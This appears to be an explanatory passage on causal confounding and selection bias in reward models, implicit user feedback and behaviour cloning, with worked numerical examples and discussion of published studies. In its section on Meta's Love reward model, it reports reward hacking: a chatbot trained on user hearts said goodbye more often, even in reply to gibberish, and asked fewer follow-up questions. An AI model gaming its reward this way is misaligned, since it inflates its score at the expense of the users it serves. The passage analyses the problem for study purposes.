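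The 76% prediction is correct for the people who usually write such prompts, but it becomes wrong when the link between author and wording changes. If the company adds a feature that rewrites every prompt in technical terms, the reward model will predict that 76% of users prefer the technical answer, but only 55% will. Even without that feature, a beginner who pastes in an error message looks like an expert and will tend to get an answer that beginners usually reject.

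The size of the error depends on how closely the type of prompt follows the type of user.

| Share of jargon prompts written by experts | Technical answer wins, jargon prompts | Technical answer wins, plain prompts | True rate for a random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% | 34% | 55% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 23.5% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 20% | 55% |

If the log records who is an expert, an analyst can estimate each group's preferences separately and average them, which gives 55% in the first three rows. But in the third row, beginners wrote only 50 of every 1,000 jargon prompts, so the estimate for beginners is noisy. In the last row they wrote none, so overlap fails and the analyst has to assume that beginners would judge answers to jargon prompts as they judge answers to plain ones.

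A reward model needs the same assumptions as off-policy evaluation, including that the log records every factor that affects both the prompt and the choice. Almost no two texts are identical, so overlap has to hold for characteristics such as accuracy, length and tone. If every accurate answer in the log is also long, we cannot tell from the log whether people liked the accuracy or the length.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) made an early case for this view. It uses data that record a single numerical reaction to each text instead of a choice between two texts. Its method has a doubly robust version, but even that cannot adjust for a user's unrecorded expertise.

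In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address a different fault, the tendency of reward models to favour long or flattering answers. They split the model's internal summary of a prompt and response into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. They train a second predictor to identify the preferred response from the other part, and train the model to remove the information that makes this possible. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the method pushes information that predicts the recorded choices into the part that sets the reward. Jargon in the prompt helps predict those choices, so training gives the model no incentive to discard it.

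Asking people for their reasons could help more. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* trains a reward model to score behaviour on the features that people mention when they explain a choice. A user who writes "I couldn't follow the first answer" has given information that was not in the prompt.

### When only some users respond

Selective feedback is a separate problem from the one in the last example, where the reward model would be wrong even if every user judged every answer. Satisfied and dissatisfied people respond at different rates, so feedback from a small share of users can mislead even if all users have the same tastes and ask the same questions.

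*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where the thumbs-up share was 34% but a corrected estimate of quality was 83%. To see how such a gap arises, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and satisfies 80% of users. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 10% of the time. The log shows 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%.

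The same log could come from a much worse chatbot. If it satisfied 40% of users, who clicked 2% of the time, while the others clicked 3.3% of the time, there would again be 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. There are two counts and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two response rates. If $k$ is the dissatisfied users' response rate divided by the satisfied users' rate, then

$$\frac{\text{share satisfied}}{\text{share dissatisfied}} = k \times \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}$$

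Here $k = 10$ gives 80% and $k = 1.67$ gives 40%.

Morandi and Viswanathan reach the same conclusion and add outside information about response rates. In their tests on simulated feedback, this brought estimates within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth, while methods with only vague assumptions about response rates were off by 22 to 33 points. They say an operator can get this information from any feedback channel by checking how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But the log already contains both counts, and they are identical for the good chatbot and the bad one. An operator who used the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as $k$ would estimate 50% satisfaction from every log, because the two ratios cancel. Finding $k$ requires knowing how some users felt when they did not click.

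Comparing two chatbots is easier than measuring one. Suppose a second chatbot gets 12 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If both chatbots have the same $k$, the second is better, whatever the value of $k$. The ranking reverses only if $k$ is more than 1.5 times as high for the first chatbot as for the second. An auditor can ask whether a difference that large is plausible, as with the sensitivity parameter Λ.

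### ImplicitRM

Companies also collect behaviour that users never meant as feedback, such as copying an answer. A copy suggests approval, but a user who does not copy an answer may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for such data called ImplicitRM. It assumes that the log records a copy only if the user is satisfied and also acts on it:

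$$\text{copy} = \text{satisfied} \times \text{acts}$$

The method trains one model to predict satisfaction, $s$, and another to predict action, $p$, both from the text. An uncopied answer may have satisfied a user who did not act, or failed to satisfy a user who would or would not have acted. ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each case. For example, the probability that the user was satisfied despite not copying is

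$$\frac{s(1-p)}{1-sp}$$

It then retrains both models as if these probabilities were correct, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if those probabilities are correct. But calculating them requires knowing how satisfied users are, which is what the method is supposed to find out.

| | Often satisfied, seldom act | Less often satisfied, act more |
|---|---|---|
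| Satisfied | 80% | 40% |
| Act | 25% | 50% |
| Copy the answer | 20% | 20% |
| Satisfied among those who did not copy | 75% | 25% |
| Satisfaction after another round of training | 80% | 40% |

The last row adds the 20% who copied to the satisfied share of the other 80%. Another round of the method returns whatever estimate it started from, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The copy rate alone shows only that satisfaction is between 20% and 100%.

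An auditor cannot even tell from the log which model estimates satisfaction and which estimates action, because the two have the same inputs, the same design and symmetric objectives. Swapping them, so that 25% of users are satisfied and 80% act, fits the log equally well.

With two further assumptions, an analyst can use copy rates to estimate the share of users each answer satisfied. The assumptions are that every satisfied user has the same chance of copying and that some answers satisfy everyone. The copy rate for those answers is then the chance that a satisfied user copies, and dividing another answer's copy rate by it gives the share of users that answer satisfied. Wang and colleagues reject the first assumption for real data because people often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation.

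Their experiments do not test the method on that problem. They took three datasets of responses with known scores, treated a score above the median as satisfaction, and simulated the copying. Dissatisfied users acted half the time, but their actions never appear in the log. Satisfied users always acted, and the researchers then hid copies at random to reach a chosen rate, so every satisfying answer had the same chance of a recorded copy. The usual methods should also work in this easier case.

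ImplicitRM predicted the known scores best. On the safety dataset, it explained 79% of the variation, compared with 75% for the best alternative and 55% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as bad. It is therefore promising for logs with uniform copying. The proof also assumes that, for a given text, satisfaction does not affect whether the user acts. This may not hold for real users, since those with an urgent problem may be both easier to please and quicker to copy.

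### Meta's Love reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model on real users, which makes it much more informative than a study without such a test. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict hearts from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

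They then checked the model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. For each version, they compared the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the model was clearly good at ranking the versions.

They then trained the chatbot with the Love model and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in an A/B test.

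| | No Love reward | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is real, because Meta assigned users to versions at random. It amounts to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The significance calculation treats the million prompts per version as independent, although one person may send many. This matters for the moderate version, where the result would no longer be significant if the variance were 17% larger. The 28% rise would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large.

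The A/B tests therefore validate the Love model as a predictor of hearts. They do not show that more hearts mean a better chatbot, and most of the other evidence casts doubt on that. The Love model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also penalised some appropriate refusals, since users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward.

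The chatbot's farewells look like a case of confounding by indication. A satisfied user who is about to leave gives the chatbot a reason to say goodbye and is also more likely to send a heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The trained chatbot said goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to gibberish and several times in a row. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

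However, farewells can explain little of the 28%. Even if saying "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, raising its share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues justify using hearts partly because they are linked to retention. A ten-point increase in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active in the second week, after adjustment for first-day use of the chatbot. But people who are enthusiastic from the start may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back. The A/B test could have shown whether the more popular version kept more users, but Han and colleagues report its effect on hearts and leave optimising for retention to future work.

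### Agents that copy experts

Imitation learning trains an agent on records of what experts did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation. For example, Pei and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate doctors' sepsis treatments. The agent needs no reward, but it can still make mistakes if the experts saw something the records omit.

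Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 30% in severe patients but raises it from 10% to 15% in mild ones. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, and 22.5% of all patients die. The log omits severity, so a model trained to imitate the doctors learns their overall treatment rate of 50% and treats a random half of each group.

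| Policy | Offline estimate without severity | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The clone | 22.5% | 26.25% |
| Treat all | 27% | 22.5% |
| Treat none | 18% | 30% |

The clone's action probabilities match the recorded propensities exactly, so every importance weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives 22.5%. Because overlap is perfect and the methods agree, the clone seems as good as the doctors, but in use it would cause 37.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Offline evaluation cannot distinguish the clone from the doctors because their action probabilities are identical given the recorded data.

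The loss depends on how well the experts used their private information. Let $\tau$ be the treatment's effect on the risk of death, and $\pi_b$ the doctors' true probability of treating, given both the record $x$ and what only they saw. Then

$$\text{deaths under the clone} - \text{deaths under the doctors} = -\,E\big[\text{Cov}(\pi_b, \tau \mid x)\big]$$

In the example, the covariance is −3.75 percentage points because doctors mostly treated the patients whom treatment helps. In the original example of 1,000 patients, treatment helped everyone equally, so the covariance was zero and a clone would have matched the doctors' 30% despite strong confounding. If the doctors' hunches were harmful, the clone would do better than the doctors.

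*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a starker example. Drones film cars on a highway, and an agent learns to drive from the recorded positions and speeds. The human drivers also respond to the brake lights of the car in front, which the drones cannot record. In a simplified version, the human always earns the maximum reward of 1. An agent that perfectly copies the human's behaviour from the recorded data earns 0.5 on average, the same as an agent that acts at random.

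Zhang and colleagues also prove exactly when imitation is guaranteed to work for a given causal graph. The recorded information must block every path that links the expert's action to the reward, other than the action's own effect. Cloning would be safe if the brake lights influenced the drivers but did not otherwise affect the reward, but if they affect both, no policy based on position and speed is certain to match the humans. Particular data can still make imitation possible, and Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding such cases. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the question to several decisions in a row, using the example of a driver who hears car horns that a video-only dataset leaves out.

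A sequence of decisions can also give the agent clues. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what only the expert saw from disturbances that nobody saw. In their airline example, the staff who set ticket prices know about holidays and local events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final prices, but the staff do not know those costs when they set the profit margin. An imitator should try to infer the events and ignore the fluctuations. If $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, they look for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

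$$E\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

The older history, $h_{t-k}$, serves as an instrument. It helps predict the present situation but is unrelated to the current disturbance, provided that disturbances at least $k$ steps apart are independent. The method also assumes that disturbances add to the expert's action. A larger $k$ makes the independence assumption safer, but the older history then predicts the present situation less well.

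This method can recover the expert's private knowledge only as far as the history reveals it. In the hospital example, there is one decision and no history, so the method could not improve on the clone. Earlier researchers instead let the agent act and asked the expert what they would have done. Shao and colleagues note that this can work despite hidden confounders, but that many fields have no expert available to answer.

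### Checks for each kind of model

For a reward model trained on choices, an auditor can break the link between prompts and their authors by having randomly chosen users judge the answers. In the example, the auditor would show 100 such users the jargon prompts and both answers. About 55 would prefer the technical answer, while the reward model predicts 76, a gap of about four times its standard error. An easier check uses only the log. If adding account age or the user's profession improves predictions of the choice for the same kind of text, then the text alone does not determine what people want. If predictions don't improve, that proves little, since perhaps neither variable reflects expertise.

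When the training data are clicks, copies or hearts, the auditor should ask a random sample of users, including those who did nothing, whether the answer satisfied them. Some will not reply. If 80 out of 100 reply and 64 of those are satisfied, between 64% and 84% of the sample is satisfied, depending on the other 20. That interval is wide, even before allowing for sampling error, but it is narrow enough to distinguish the 80% and 40% that ImplicitRM cannot tell apart.

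If a company also trains a chatbot on such a reward, an A/B test should measure outcomes outside the reward, such as factual accuracy, retention and whether users had to ask again. The company should also recheck the reward model's predictions after training. The Love model's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The model ranked the versions correctly but overestimated both increases.

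To audit a clone, the auditor asks a second doctor to decide on the same patients without seeing the first doctor's choices. If the doctors used only the record, under which every patient has a 50% chance of treatment, they would agree half the time. In the example they agree on 68% of patients, because both can see who is severely ill. With 200 patients, the 18-point difference is about five times its standard error, so the auditor would know that the doctors share information that the clone lacks.

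The information, such as a drug shortage that affected both doctors' choices, might be irrelevant to survival. The auditor can ask the doctors for their reasons and add the missing column if it matters. A trial comparing the clone with the doctors would measure the harm directly, but would need about 2,050 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it.
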